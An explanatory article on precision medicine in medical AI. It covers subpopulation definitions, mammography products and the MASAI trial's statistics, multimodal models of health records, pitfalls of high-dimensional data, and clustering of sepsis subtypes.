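# Precision medicine in medical AI: finding patient subpopulations, predicting for individuals, and validating the products

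## What precision medicine claims, and how AI products come to assume it

In precision medicine, doctors group people by measurable differences and fit prevention or treatment to each group. Cancer medicine adopted this approach early. A laboratory tests a breast tumour for certain molecules and the oncologist chooses drugs based on the results, so two women with the same diagnosis may get different prescriptions. In 2015 President Barack Obama announced $215 million for a US Precision Medicine Initiative, now a research programme called All of Us, which set out to follow a million Americans.

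Precision medicine uses artificial intelligence because a genome, a scan or ten years of hospital records yield more measurements than any doctor can weigh. Machine learning (software that picks up patterns from examples) can reduce these measurements to one output, such as a risk, a disease subtype or a suggested drug. The makers of products that do this often don't mention precision medicine, but their products depend on it.

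### The 2011 definition and its history

The usual starting point is the glossary of the US National Research Council's *Toward Precision Medicine* (2011), which defines precision medicine as the tailoring of treatment to each patient's characteristics. The committee meant "the ability to classify individuals into subpopulations" that differ in their susceptibility to a disease, in the biology or likely course of the disease, or in their response to a specific treatment, not the creation of drugs or devices unique to one patient. Doctors can then concentrate treatment on the people who will benefit and spare everyone else the expense and side effects. A subpopulation, in this sense, is a set of patients defined by a stated rule that a doctor could apply to a new patient.

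Most of this wording comes from a 2008 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which used the term "personalized medicine" and listed only susceptibility and response to treatment. The 2011 glossary added the biology and course of the disease. This addition matters for AI products because, under the 2011 wording, sorting patients by outlook alone already counts as precision medicine. But precision medicine is also supposed to direct treatment to those who will benefit, and that requires knowing how patients' responses to treatment differ. Patients can have a worse outlook than others without responding differently to any drug.

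The National Institutes of Health asked a National Research Council committee how to build a new classification of disease based on molecular biology, and the committee's report opens with reasons for wanting one. Carl Linnaeus, who gave biology its system for naming species, also published a classification of diseases in 1763. Because he had no germ theory, he listed rabies as a psychiatric disorder. A 1911 official list of causes of death grouped lung and brain cancer under "cancer of other organs or not specified" and did not distinguish type 1 from type 2 diabetes. To illustrate medicine at the time of the report, the committee invented two typical patients. One has breast cancer, and her doctor can use her tumour's markers to choose among therapies. The other has type 2 diabetes at 40. He will probably get metformin, a drug then more than fifty years old, because no molecular information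 exists to fit his treatment to his risk of kidney failure or blindness.

### Stratified, precision and individualised medicine

Martel, José-Garcia and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence for precision medicine* that people use "precision", "personalized" and "individualized" interchangeably. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, in *Precision Medicine* (updated in March 2026), calls the three terms generally analogous. But they can stand for claims of quite different strength.

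Stratified medicine divides patients into a few groups by one or two markers, such as whether a tumour carries a certain receptor. Precision medicine does the same with more measurements and finer groups, down to a score on a continuous scale. Individualised medicine, taken literally, claims that one drug will work better than another for a particular patient. The most direct evidence for such a claim would come from the patient's own response to both drugs, for instance in a trial that alternates between them. The National Research Council committee preferred "precision" because people had misread "personalized", a word already common in advertisements, as a promise of unique treatments. It used "precision" colloquially, to mean both accuracy and exactness.

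Precision medicine sorts patients by biomarkers. The committee's glossary defines a biomarker as a characteristic that is objectively measured as an indicator of normal biology, disease, or the body's response to a therapy. Blood sugar and mutations are biomarkers, and a number that software computes from an X-ray image can be one too. A biomarker need not cause anything. In *Artificial Intelligence Model Development and Validation*, Liu, Estiri and colleagues (2022) give the deliberately silly example of a model that predicts heart attacks partly from hair colour. White-haired people do have more heart attacks, so hair colour improves the model's predictions. That might be enough for an insurer, but dyeing the hair black would not prevent heart attacks.

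### Products that assume the idea without stating it

Madai and Higgins (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argued that many developers of medical AI are running precision medicine projects without knowing it, and so underestimate the clinical testing they will need. They gave no count of such projects, and they asked for conceptual work to settle which applications belong to precision medicine. One way to do this is to ask what must be true of patients for the software's output to be useful.

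Some software marks suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. Radiologists already do this job, and a biopsy can show whether the software is right about a spot, so judging it requires no theory about different kinds of breast cancer patient. Makers and researchers therefore test it against known answers. *ESR Essentials* (2025), practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study in which software raised radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) from 83% to 86% and their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) from 77% to 79%. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* (2022) reports that makers tested 35 of 45 US devices for triage, detection and diagnosis by running the software on its own, and the other ten in studies with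 human readers. Such tests are suited to checking whether software reads images well, but they don't show whether patients live longer.

Most authorised medical AI interprets images or signals. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) sorted the 1,357 entries on the US regulator's list in January 2026 and put 57.5% in this category. Another 28.0% fell under decision support and prediction, but this figure doesn't measure how many products assume precision medicine, because the category includes software that only alerts a radiologist to a suspected brain bleed. Treatment planning, with 7.7%, covers tasks such as radiotherapy planning and surgical navigation, which seldom involve choosing between drugs for different sorts of patient.

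Some products predict a future risk, so they have no radiologist's reading to reproduce. The FDA (2025), the US regulator, authorised one called Allix5, software from the company Clairity that uses an ordinary screening mammogram to estimate the percentage chance that a woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years. (Other models look further ahead, including one that estimates ten-year prostate cancer risk.) The FDA's order states that Allix5 is not for detecting cancer or recommending care. Yet among the dangers of a wrong score, the order lists needless imaging or preventive measures for women who score falsely high and missed ones for women who score falsely low, which can happen only if somebody acts on the score.

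AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines* reports that the 2026 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, count a woman as being at increased risk if AI analysis of her mammogram gives a five-year breast cancer risk of 1.7% or more. The guidelines link that result to supplemental imaging and risk reduction. The AI's maker claims only that the risk estimate is accurate, but the guideline also depends on women above 1.7% being better off with different care.

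Some AI goes further by identifying disease subtypes or suggesting drugs. Martel and colleagues describe a model that distinguishes ten subtypes of dementia, and methods that divide patients with systemic sclerosis, an autoimmune disease that hardens the skin, into groups that respond differently to therapy. Liu and colleagues list choosing a diabetic patient's second drug after metformin as one of the tasks for AI. The committee's imaginary patient lacked this guidance in 2011.

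### A borderline case: mammography triage

In Swedish screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues tested an alternative in the MASAI trial, which they describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023). The program Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer, with about a tenth of all examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw every score, and for scores of 8 and above they also saw marks on suspicious regions.

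Triage can be called image reading, since the program looks for a cancer that is already there, but it also splits women into two groups by a stated rule and gives the groups different care. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, a 2025 review, therefore treats triage as a form of personalised screening. It does so reasonably, because triage depends on the assumption that a second reader adds almost nothing for women with low scores. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several studies) in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Triage keeps that gain only if nearly all of those extra cancers are in the top tenth of scores.

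Earlier studies on stored images gave some grounds for thinking so. The same version of the program gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which come to light after a clear screening result and before the next round. The other 55% would have gone to a single reader, although two readers had missed them too.

### Four premises

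The argument for a product that sorts patients runs through four premises.

1. Patients with one diagnosis differ in ways that matter.
2. The available data capture those differences.
3. The differences change which care is best.
4. What developers learned from past patients holds for new ones.

Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. Some people with type 2 diabetes lose their sight and others don't, so the first premise held for the committee's patient in 2011, but the second failed because his doctor had no test that captured the difference. The third can fail even when a good test exists. If a cheap and harmless pill helps everybody with the disease, a doctor who knows exactly who is at high risk will still prescribe it to all of them.

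Products rely on different premises, and sorting them by premise avoids a problem with sorting them by function. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, divides clinical AI into diagnostic, prognostic, therapeutic and workflow systems but acknowledges that some belong in more than one class.

| What the software returns | Example | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A finding already present in the image | Marks on a mammogram | 2 (the image shows the disease) and 4 |
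| A level of scrutiny | Triage in the MASAI trial | 2, 4 and a narrow form of 3 (a second reader helps mainly high scorers) |
| A future risk | Allix5 | 1, 2 and 4; also 3 once the score changes care |
| A subtype | Ten forms of dementia | 1, 2 and 4; also 3 if the subtype is to guide treatment |
| A suggested drug | The second drug after metformin | All four |

For Allix5, the first premise becomes slightly different: women with no known cancer must differ in their risk of getting it.

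The third premise is the easiest for makers of AI products to take for granted, because they can build and sell an accurate risk score without testing that premise. Liu and colleagues recommend judging a prediction only together with the action that follows. Their example is an imaginary patient, Vera, whose risk estimate points to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. If her clinic has no equipment to monitor her heart for a day, even an accurate estimate does not help her. The product then lacks clinical utility, the term for better patient outcomes with a product than without it.

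### How to read the evidence

Training and test data bear on the second and fourth premises. In supervised learning, the most common method, developers give the software training data made up of many labelled examples, such as mammograms paired with biopsy results. The software adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels. Transpara's developers used more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries for training and testing. Their labels included cancers that were visible on an earlier mammogram but that radiologists had overlooked.

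A flexible model can also fit quirks of its training data, such as a scanner located in the ward for the sickest patients. Developers therefore measure performance on held-back data from patients not used in training. If those patients come from the same hospitals, their data may share the same quirks. For this reason, Madai and Higgins consider held-back data insufficient for a clinical product and ask for a clinical study or something close to it. External validation, which tests the finished model on patients from other places or times, partly meets this need.

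Good test results show only that a score predicts well, so the standard way to find out whether acting on it helps anyone is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which care. In the MASAI trial, a computer randomly assigned each of 105,934 women, after the X-ray, to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in every respect, including those nobody recorded. Their median ages, for example, were 53.8 and 53.7 years. Any later difference between the groups then comes from how radiologists read the images, or from chance.

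*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results: 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard double reading group. The absolute risk difference, the gap between the two rates, is 0.21 per 1,000, or one fewer interval cancer for roughly every 4,800 women. The relative risk, their ratio, is 0.88, a 12% reduction. The news site ecancer reported the 12% in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The relative figure sounds much larger than the absolute one, and a patient can learn very little from it without knowing the starting risk.

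Trials that follow patients for years often report a hazard ratio instead. The hazard is the rate at which an event, such as death, strikes at a given moment among the people it has not yet struck. A hazard ratio of 0.5 means that treated patients run half that rate. If the ratio stays constant over time, the share of treated patients still free of the event is the untreated share raised to the power of the hazard ratio:

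S_treated = S_untreated ^ HR

Suppose that 40 of 100 untreated patients die within five years. A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.5 raises the share who survive from 60% to the square root of 0.60, about 77%, so 23 patients die instead of 40. Among 100 patients with milder disease, of whom only 2 would die untreated, the same hazard ratio saves one. So a drug that works equally well for everyone in relative terms can be worth its side effects for the first group and not for the second. The third premise can be true in this weaker sense, which requires only a good estimate of risk. The stronger sense, in which the drug itself works better in some patients than in others, takes much more evidence.

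Researchers usually express the uncertainty in such figures as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For the MASAI ratio of 0.88, the interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third in interval cancers to a rise of 18%. The trial aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading produced at most 20% more interval cancers, and it succeeded because the upper limit was 18%. It did not establish a reduction, so ecancer overstated the result when it wrote that AI-supported screening "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%. The evidence for better detection at screening is firmer, with a sensitivity of 80.5% against 73.8%.

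The interval is wide because even the whole trial had only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. Testing whether the benefit differs between subpopulations means dividing those cancers further, by age or breast density for example, and each subgroup then has a wider interval than the whole trial. Madai and Higgins warn that confirmatory studies in precision medicine are expensive because they must enrol enough patients for every subgroup. Enrolling more women would not have been enough to test the triage rule itself, because Transpara never scored the control group's mammograms. The trial therefore cannot show whether women with a score of 9, say, did better or worse with one reader than similar women did with two.

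## How AI combines many measurements of one patient

Precision medicine depends on data about how patients with the same diagnosis differ, but hospitals keep those data in incompatible forms. A biopsy is a stained slice of tissue on glass. A gene-expression test returns about 20,000 readings, one per gene, and a heart attack from ten years ago may be recorded only as a code and a date. A statistical model requires each patient's data as a row of numbers. Until recently, people had to supply those numbers, with a pathologist grading the slide and a researcher deciding which codes to count. Neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, can compute them from the raw image or record, so one formula can combine a biopsy and a blood test.

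Researchers want to combine data sources because each has weaknesses. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues list these for cancer in *Discovery of predictive biomarkers for cancer therapy through computational approaches*. Health records follow a patient for years but have no standard format. DNA tests are reliable and fairly cheap, but the targeted ones show little beyond whether certain alterations are present. Gene expression data is much richer, but it is noisy and changes over time. Single-cell methods can tell apart the cells in a tumour, but hospitals don't use them in routine care because they are slow and expensive.

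### From a slide to a row of numbers

The company Artera built software that scores prostate cancers from biopsy slides and a few clinical facts. Its researchers described a prognostic model, which estimates a patient's outcome under a given course of care, in *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning* (Esteva, Feng and colleagues, 2022). In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang and colleagues, 2023), they adapted it to identify men who benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy, and tested the result on data from a randomised trial.

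Spratt and colleagues used stored slides from earlier trials. Software divided the tissue on each scanned slide into patches of 256 by 256 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, one patch holds 196,608 numbers. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network of a type first developed for ordinary photographs, on more than 2.5 million patches from four trials. Training went through all the patches 200 times and used no diagnoses or outcomes.

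A network can learn without such labels if its training task has answers that come from the images themselves. Here the software made altered copies of each patch, for example by cropping, recolouring or blurring it, and the network had to tell whether two copies came from the same original. Because the alterations change colour and sharpness, training favours features that survive them, such as the shape and spacing of glands. The method suits medicine because there are many patches to train on but few recorded outcomes. Spratt and colleagues had only 2,024 men for the later step that used outcomes.

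Esteva and colleagues describe how the earlier model combined its measurements. Their network reduced each patch to 128 numbers, called features, which have no names or units. A smaller network discarded patches of blank glass. The researchers had 10.05 million patches from 5,654 men, roughly 1,800 per man, and averaged each man's patches into a single set of 128 numbers. They then added six clinical variables: age, the level of PSA (a protein in the blood that prostate tumours raise), the tumour's stage, and three versions of the Gleason score, a pathologist's grade of how abnormal the tissue looks. A program called CatBoost used the resulting 134 numbers to estimate risk. It builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it.

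Averaging dilutes the signal from a small aggressive spot. A spot that fills 1% of a man's patches shifts his average by only 1% of the difference between that spot and the rest of his tissue. It is also hard to know what the features measure. Esteva and colleagues asked a pathologist to describe patches that the network represented similarly. The pathologist could name the kind of tissue, but the researchers did not determine which features drive a prediction, leaving that to later work. Spratt and colleagues report that image features and the Gleason score together accounted for over 86% of their model's prediction. That figure includes the Gleason score, which doctors already had, so it doesn't isolate the network's contribution.

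### Joining data early, midway or late

Developers can combine data types at different stages, and *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) gives the usual definitions. In early joining, one model receives all the inputs together, raw or lightly processed. In intermediate joining, a separate network condenses each data type, and further layers combine the results. In late joining, each data type has its own complete model, and only the predictions are combined, by voting or averaging.

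*Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026), a study of Swedish cancer patients, tested all three. For early joining, the researchers averaged each patient's laboratory values over time, put the averages in one table with medications and fixed characteristics, and trained ordinary classifiers on it. They left out doctors' notes because free text doesn't fit in such a table. For late joining, they took a weighted average of the best single-source predictions, giving more weight to sources that had predicted better. For intermediate joining, which took the most work, they removed the last layer from the best network for each source, joined the outputs end to end, trained new layers on top, and then adjusted all the layers together.

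Late joining is convenient when a patient lacks a scan, because the remaining models still work. But it misses interactions between measurements. If a mutation matters only in tumours with a certain appearance, a gene model and a slide model trained separately cannot detect this. Early and intermediate joining can, if there are enough patients to learn from.

*Trimodal Deep Learning for Glioma Survival Prediction* (2026) combined slides, gene expression and MRI to predict survival in patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. With all three sources, early joining scored 0.854 and late joining 0.804, apparently because late joining gave each source a third of the weight, which reduced the influence of gene expression, the strongest one. With only slides and gene expression, in 376 patients, late joining scored 0.817 and early joining 0.806. Training all the layers together did worst, at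 0.777, because the network fitted quirks of those patients. Yet the same approach did best for gene expression with MRI, where there were only 47 patients. Differences of a few hundredths in groups this small could easily be due to chance, so they don't support a general ranking of the methods.

*MULTIBENCH++* (2025) is a broader comparison that covers 37 datasets, many from outside medicine. In its tests, more elaborate methods of combining data types gave the highest accuracy on 25 of the 37. Simply placing the inputs side by side failed where the data types corresponded only loosely, and brought no gain on eICU, a collection of intensive-care records on which accuracy had already levelled off.

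The names of these methods can be misleading. Esteva and colleagues call their method "joint fusion", but they finished training the image network before adding any clinical variables, so it looks more like early joining under the definitions above. Readers can compare studies more reliably by checking which parts the researchers trained together than by relying on the name.

### Models of whole health records

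Chatbots run on transformers, networks that learn to predict the next word from the words before it. Several groups have trained transformers on medical events instead of words. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a model called Delphi-2M on 402,799 volunteers from UK Biobank, a British research project. The model's input for each person is a list of diagnoses with the age at which each first appeared, plus sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking.

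From that list Delphi-2M computes a daily rate λ for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. If the rate stays constant, the probability that a disease appears within t days is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

A rate of 0.0001 per day gives a 3.6% chance within a year. The probability that a particular disease comes next is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The researchers can simulate decades of a person's future health by drawing the next event and its date at random according to these rates, adding both to the list, and repeating.

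Shmatko and colleagues measured Delphi-2M's accuracy with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a person who went on to develop the disease than to one who didn't. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 across diseases, and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. In an external validation on 1.93 million Danes it reached 0.67, against 0.69 in the matching British test, even though the Danish registers had no information on smoking, drinking or weight. They calculated these figures within five-year age bands and separately for each sex, so the model got no credit for predicting that older people fall ill more often. Its predicted rates also closely matched the observed number of cases, a property called calibration.

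The largest models come from Epic, a company that makes hospital record software. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the records of 118 million patients. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) used 172 million and added data on children, deaths and blood pressure. To convert records into events, the earlier work sorted every laboratory result into one of ten bins holding equal numbers of results, which could put a mildly raised value and a critical one together. The new model has 30 bins, with finer ones at the extremes. Its errors in predicting blood sugar and cholesterol were 18–46% lower, though it was also larger and differed in other ways.

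To estimate a patient's risk of death, Nagarathnam and colleagues simulate 60 futures and count the share that contain a death, so the smallest nonzero risk they can estimate from one batch is 1 in 60, or 1.7%. The AUC was 0.942 for death within 30 days of hospital admission and 0.921 for death within a year of an outpatient visit. In hospices, where nearly everyone is very ill, it fell to 0.82–0.85. Unlike Delphi-2M's, these AUCs cover adults of all ages, so they include whatever age alone can predict. The researchers also discarded simulations that ran too long to finish, which removes more of the patients with crowded records.

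Medical records include measurements of a patient only from when they see a doctor. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) presents HealthFormer, a model that uses data from planned tests of about 15,000 volunteers. It places 667 kinds of measurement in one dated sequence, including blood tests, body scans, sleep, gut bacteria and continuous glucose readings. These data are far more detailed per person than medical records, but they cover about one ten-thousandth as many people as the data behind Epic's newest model.

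### What many measurements cost

All of these are high-dimensional data, meaning they have very many measurements per patient, often more than there are patients. Even twenty yes/no facts, such as whether a woman smokes or carries a certain mutation, allow 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. A study of 10,000 patients can cover at most 10,000 of them, or under 1%, so it has no patients for most combinations. Each additional yes/no fact halves the share it can cover.

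Continuous measurements have the same problem. Suppose a researcher wants the 1% of patients most like a new one on twenty unrelated measurements, each spread evenly over its range. To include that many patients, the researcher must accept values spanning 79% of each measurement's range (0.01 to the power 1/20), so the selected patients are hardly similar to the new one.

Models reduce the number of risks to estimate by assuming a pattern. Logistic regression, the standard formula for yes/no outcomes, assumes that each fact multiplies the odds by its own fixed factor. Twenty facts then need 21 numbers instead of a million. This assumption fails if, for example, a mutation is dangerous only in smokers. Flexible networks assume less but need more data, and even the most compact network in the glioma study had 537,000 adjustable parameters for 376 patients. Real measurements overlap a good deal,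 since heavier people, for example, tend to have higher blood pressure and blood sugar. This overlap makes the problem milder than the raw count implies, and it is also why 128 numbers can represent a patch of tissue.

Testing many measurements one at a time also produces false positives. If none of 20,000 genes is related to whether a cancer returns, a researcher who compares each gene between patients who relapsed and patients who didn't will still find p-values below 0.05 in about 5% of the tests. Keeping the genes below that cutoff would therefore select about 1,000 genes by chance. The smallest p-value would be around 0.00005, which looks like strong evidence.

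If 100 of the genes matter and the tests catch 80 of them, the other 19,900 still yield about 995 false findings, so about 7% of the genes on the resulting list matter. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to 0.0000025, keeps the chance of any false finding below 5% but misses many weak, real effects. Researchers often compromise by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings on the list, at 5% or 10%.

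The same problem can spoil a test of a finished model. If a researcher picks the 50 most promising genes using every patient and only then sets some patients aside for testing, the test patients have already influenced the choice of genes. A model built on 50 irrelevant genes will then seem to work. The researcher has to select the genes again using only the training patients. Wang and colleagues observe that many candidate markers for choosing cancer drugs reproduce poorly, and that only a few found by computation have reached clinics or are on their way there. False findings are probably one reason, along with laboratory noise and differences between patient groups.

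### Gaps in the data, and the marks of hospitals and scanners

If each of twenty measurements is missing for 5% of patients, independently of the others, only 36% of patients have all twenty. A study that drops everyone else discards most of its data. Researchers can instead estimate a missing value from a patient's other measurements. Shmatko and colleagues did this for the older risk scores that they compared with Delphi-2M. They filled the gaps five times and pooled the results, because a single estimate would look as certain as a real measurement.

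Gaps in the data are seldom random, however. Epic's data reliably include deaths in hospital but may miss a death at home, in which case the model treats the patient as having no further events. A doctor's order for a test is informative even before the result arrives, because the doctor suspected something. Nagarathnam and colleagues give the model a separate event for taking a sample, so it can use this information. This is legitimate for prediction, but the signal will change if the hospital changes its ordering habits.

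UK Biobank recruited living volunteers, mostly aged 40 to 70, so its data contain no deaths before the date each person joined. Volunteers reported their smoking and drinking habits when they joined, so a model could have learned that answering the questionnaire raises the risk of death. To prevent this, Shmatko and colleagues randomly moved the dates of those answers by anything from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They acknowledge that this probably also weakened the model's estimate of smoking's true effect.

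Shmatko and colleagues could not remove every such trace. Some volunteers' data include hospital records and others' don't, and Delphi-2M learned the difference. Its predicted rates for diseases that appear only in hospital records were on average ten times higher in people who had another hospital entry. For septicaemia, a life-threatening blood infection that hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the rate was eight times higher. Part of the increase is real, since people who have been in hospital are sicker, but they conclude that part is an artefact of which records the project had obtained.

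Images can carry the same kind of signature. If the hospital that takes the hardest cases also stains its biopsy slides darker than others do, a network can learn to associate darker stain with severe disease, just as it can be misled by a scanner in the ward for the sickest patients. Training on recoloured copies of the slides, as Artera did, should reduce the problem but not remove it, because hospitals also differ in how they cut tissue and prepare slides.

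Artera's researchers scanned every slide on the same model of scanner. This prevents differences between scanners from being mistaken for biological differences, but it does not show how the features behave on another machine. Differences between trials can also be mistaken for effects of treatment. To develop the hormone-therapy version, Spratt and colleagues took all the men who had the therapy from one trial and all the men who did not from another, which is one reason their later test on a randomised trial mattered. *Implementation of AI in Precision Medicine* (Bender, Faraj and Bhardwaj, 2025), a review of 108 articles, found repeated reports of models that performed inconsistently outside the institution where they were trained.

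### What extra data add to simple clinical variables

The fairest way to test a more complex model is to compare it with a simple model fitted to the same patients. Published comparisons vary in how closely they follow this approach.

| Work | Data in the richer model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esteva and colleagues | Slides and six clinical variables | Three standard risk groups | AUC of 0.84 against 0.74 for distant spread within five years |
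| Lutsker and colleagues | HealthFormer's features from one visit | Age, sex and body mass index | Better on 27 of 30 outcomes; largest gain 0.13 |
| Shmatko and colleagues | Past diagnoses and lifestyle | Age and sex | 17% of simulated diagnoses correct in the first year, against 12–13% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | Past diagnoses and lifestyle | HbA1c, a blood-sugar test, alone | Worse at predicting diabetes |
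| Nagarathnam and colleagues | Whole record | A model trained only to predict readmission | AUC of 0.799 against 0.719 |

The prostate comparison favors the slides because the risk groups compress PSA, stage and Gleason score into three levels, while Artera's model received the actual values and the man's age. Esteva and colleagues tested slides alone and slides with clinical variables, but reported no model that used only the six clinical variables, so it is unknown how much of the 0.10 difference came from the images. They also chose their test patients so that the risk groups would score between 0.70 and 0.75, the range in earlier studies. This excluded any split of the patients on which the risk groups happened to score higher.

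HealthFormer's accuracy measure is the C-index, which resembles the AUC but also takes account of when events happen. Its biggest gain over a simple model using age, sex and body mass index was for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease caused mainly by smoking, and the simple model didn't include smoking. The next biggest gains were 0.09 for kidney disease and 0.07 for high blood pressure, so the gain for stroke was at most 0.07. HealthFormer also beat an established clinical score for stroke by 0.17, which implies that the simple model, refitted to UK Biobank, beat that score by about 0.10 or more. Beating a published score is therefore weak evidence that new data types help, because some of the gain comes from refitting to the local population.

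In a nutrition trial of 200 people, adding glucose readings, diet logs and interim check-ups to baseline data raised the average correlation between HealthFormer's predicted six-month changes and the actual changes from 0.39 to 0.64. However, some of the interim check-ups would have recorded a change already under way.

Simple methods can also outperform complex ones on ordinary records. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, counted how often each of 388 categories of diagnosis and drug appeared in a patient's last year and in all earlier years, and fed the 776 counts to standard tabular models. On each patient's earliest prediction, these models had the highest AUC in five of eight tasks. A pipeline of language models had the highest in the other three, and a transformer pretrained on records did not lead in any. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026)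 cites earlier work in which a patient's most recent laboratory value predicted the next one better than record models or the language model GPT-4o did.

Results are more favourable for cancer prediction. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), record models predicting three years ahead outperformed a standard tabular model predicting one year ahead, although the tabular model used only diagnoses. The amount of training data may explain part of the disagreement, since Waxler and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the size of the model and its training set. But their largest model did worse than purpose-built models at predicting heart attacks, strokes and heart failure in patients treated for high cholesterol, and they could not explain why.

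## Subtypes found by clustering

Risk models learn from labelled examples, but a researcher who suspects that a disease has several forms has no labels showing which patient has which form. The usual approach is to use clustering methods, which group patients by how similar their measurements are, and to treat the groups as proposed subtypes. Medical papers also call these phenotypes or subphenotypes. *Artificial Intelligence- and Machine Learning-Assisted Subphenotyping for Personalized Immunotherapy in Sepsis* (Kyriazopoulou, Karakike and Myrianthefs, 2026) uses "endotype" for a subtype with its own biological mechanism.

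Sepsis is a good example here because researchers have both proposed subtypes and tried to reproduce them. In sepsis, an infection provokes a response that damages the patient's own organs. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical subphenotypes and molecular endotypes in sepsis*, cite an estimate of 11 million deaths from it in 2017. Most drugs aimed at this harmful response have failed in large trials. One possible reason is that "sepsis" covers several conditions, and a drug that helps patients with one harms patients with another, so the effects cancel out in the trial's average.

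### How clustering works

The SENECA project (Sepsis Endotyping in Emergency Care) used most of the standard steps. In *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis* (2019), Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues started with records of 20,189 patients who arrived with sepsis at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals between 2010 and 2012. They chose 29 routine variables, such as age, blood pressure and blood tests of the liver and kidneys, and took each patient's most abnormal value for each variable from the first six hours in hospital.

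These variables come in different units, so the researchers standardised them. They subtracted the mean from each value and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread:

z = (x − mean) / SD

The mean heart rate was 97 beats a minute with a standard deviation of 22, so a heart rate of 119 becomes +1. Bicarbonate, which falls when the blood turns acidic, had a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, so 20 becomes −1. Without standardising, platelet counts would outweigh bicarbonate, because they often differ by 100 or more between patients. Standardising gives every variable equal weight, so the choice of variables still matters. Creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail, so including both gives kidney function twice the weight.

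Many patients lacked some of the 29 measurements. Seymour and colleagues estimated the missing values several times, as Delphi-2M's researchers did, to produce several completed copies of the data.

They then used k-means, the most common clustering method. The researcher picks a number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the patients. It assigns each patient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats both steps until no patient changes cluster. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between patients and their centres, where each squared distance is the sum of the squared differences across all the standardised variables.

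A different starting point, or a slightly different set of patients, can produce different clusters. Researchers using consensus clustering therefore repeat the procedure on many random subsets. In *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026) repeated SENECA's method in Europe and drew 20 random subsets from each of 11 completed copies of their data, each with 80% of the patients. For every pair of patients, researchers take the runs that included both and calculate the share in which the two were in the same cluster. A share near 0 or 1 means that the runs agree about that pair. The reasoning, as in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, is that patients who always end up together very likely belong to the same group.

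The total distance shrinks whenever k grows, so it can't be used to choose the number of clusters. Seymour and colleagues looked for clusters of reasonable size whose members ended up together in more than 80% of runs, and found little gain beyond four clusters. Such criteria often leave room for judgement. In *Derivation of a novel clinical phenotype of sepsis in critically ill patients*, a study of 348 Chinese patients, two, three and four clusters all exceeded 80%, and the researchers chose three. Researchers who use neural networks still have to choose the number of clusters. *Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping* describes a network that condensed each patient's record into features before k-means grouped the patients into six subtypes.

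To classify a new patient, a doctor's software standardises the patient's values in the same way and finds the nearest centre. Hierarchical clustering doesn't provide such a rule, because it merges the most similar patients, then the most similar groups, into a tree that has no centres. Researchers need an extra approximation to place anyone who wasn't in the original data, as Acharya and Yener (2026) explain in *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies*.

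Latent class analysis uses a statistical model instead of distances. It assumes that patients come from a few hidden classes and estimates the size and typical values of each class. It then gives each patient a probability of belonging to each class. If one of two classes contains 30% of patients, and a patient's results are five times as likely in that class as in the other, the probability that the patient belongs to it is 0.3 × 5 / (0.3 × 5 + 0.7), or 68%.

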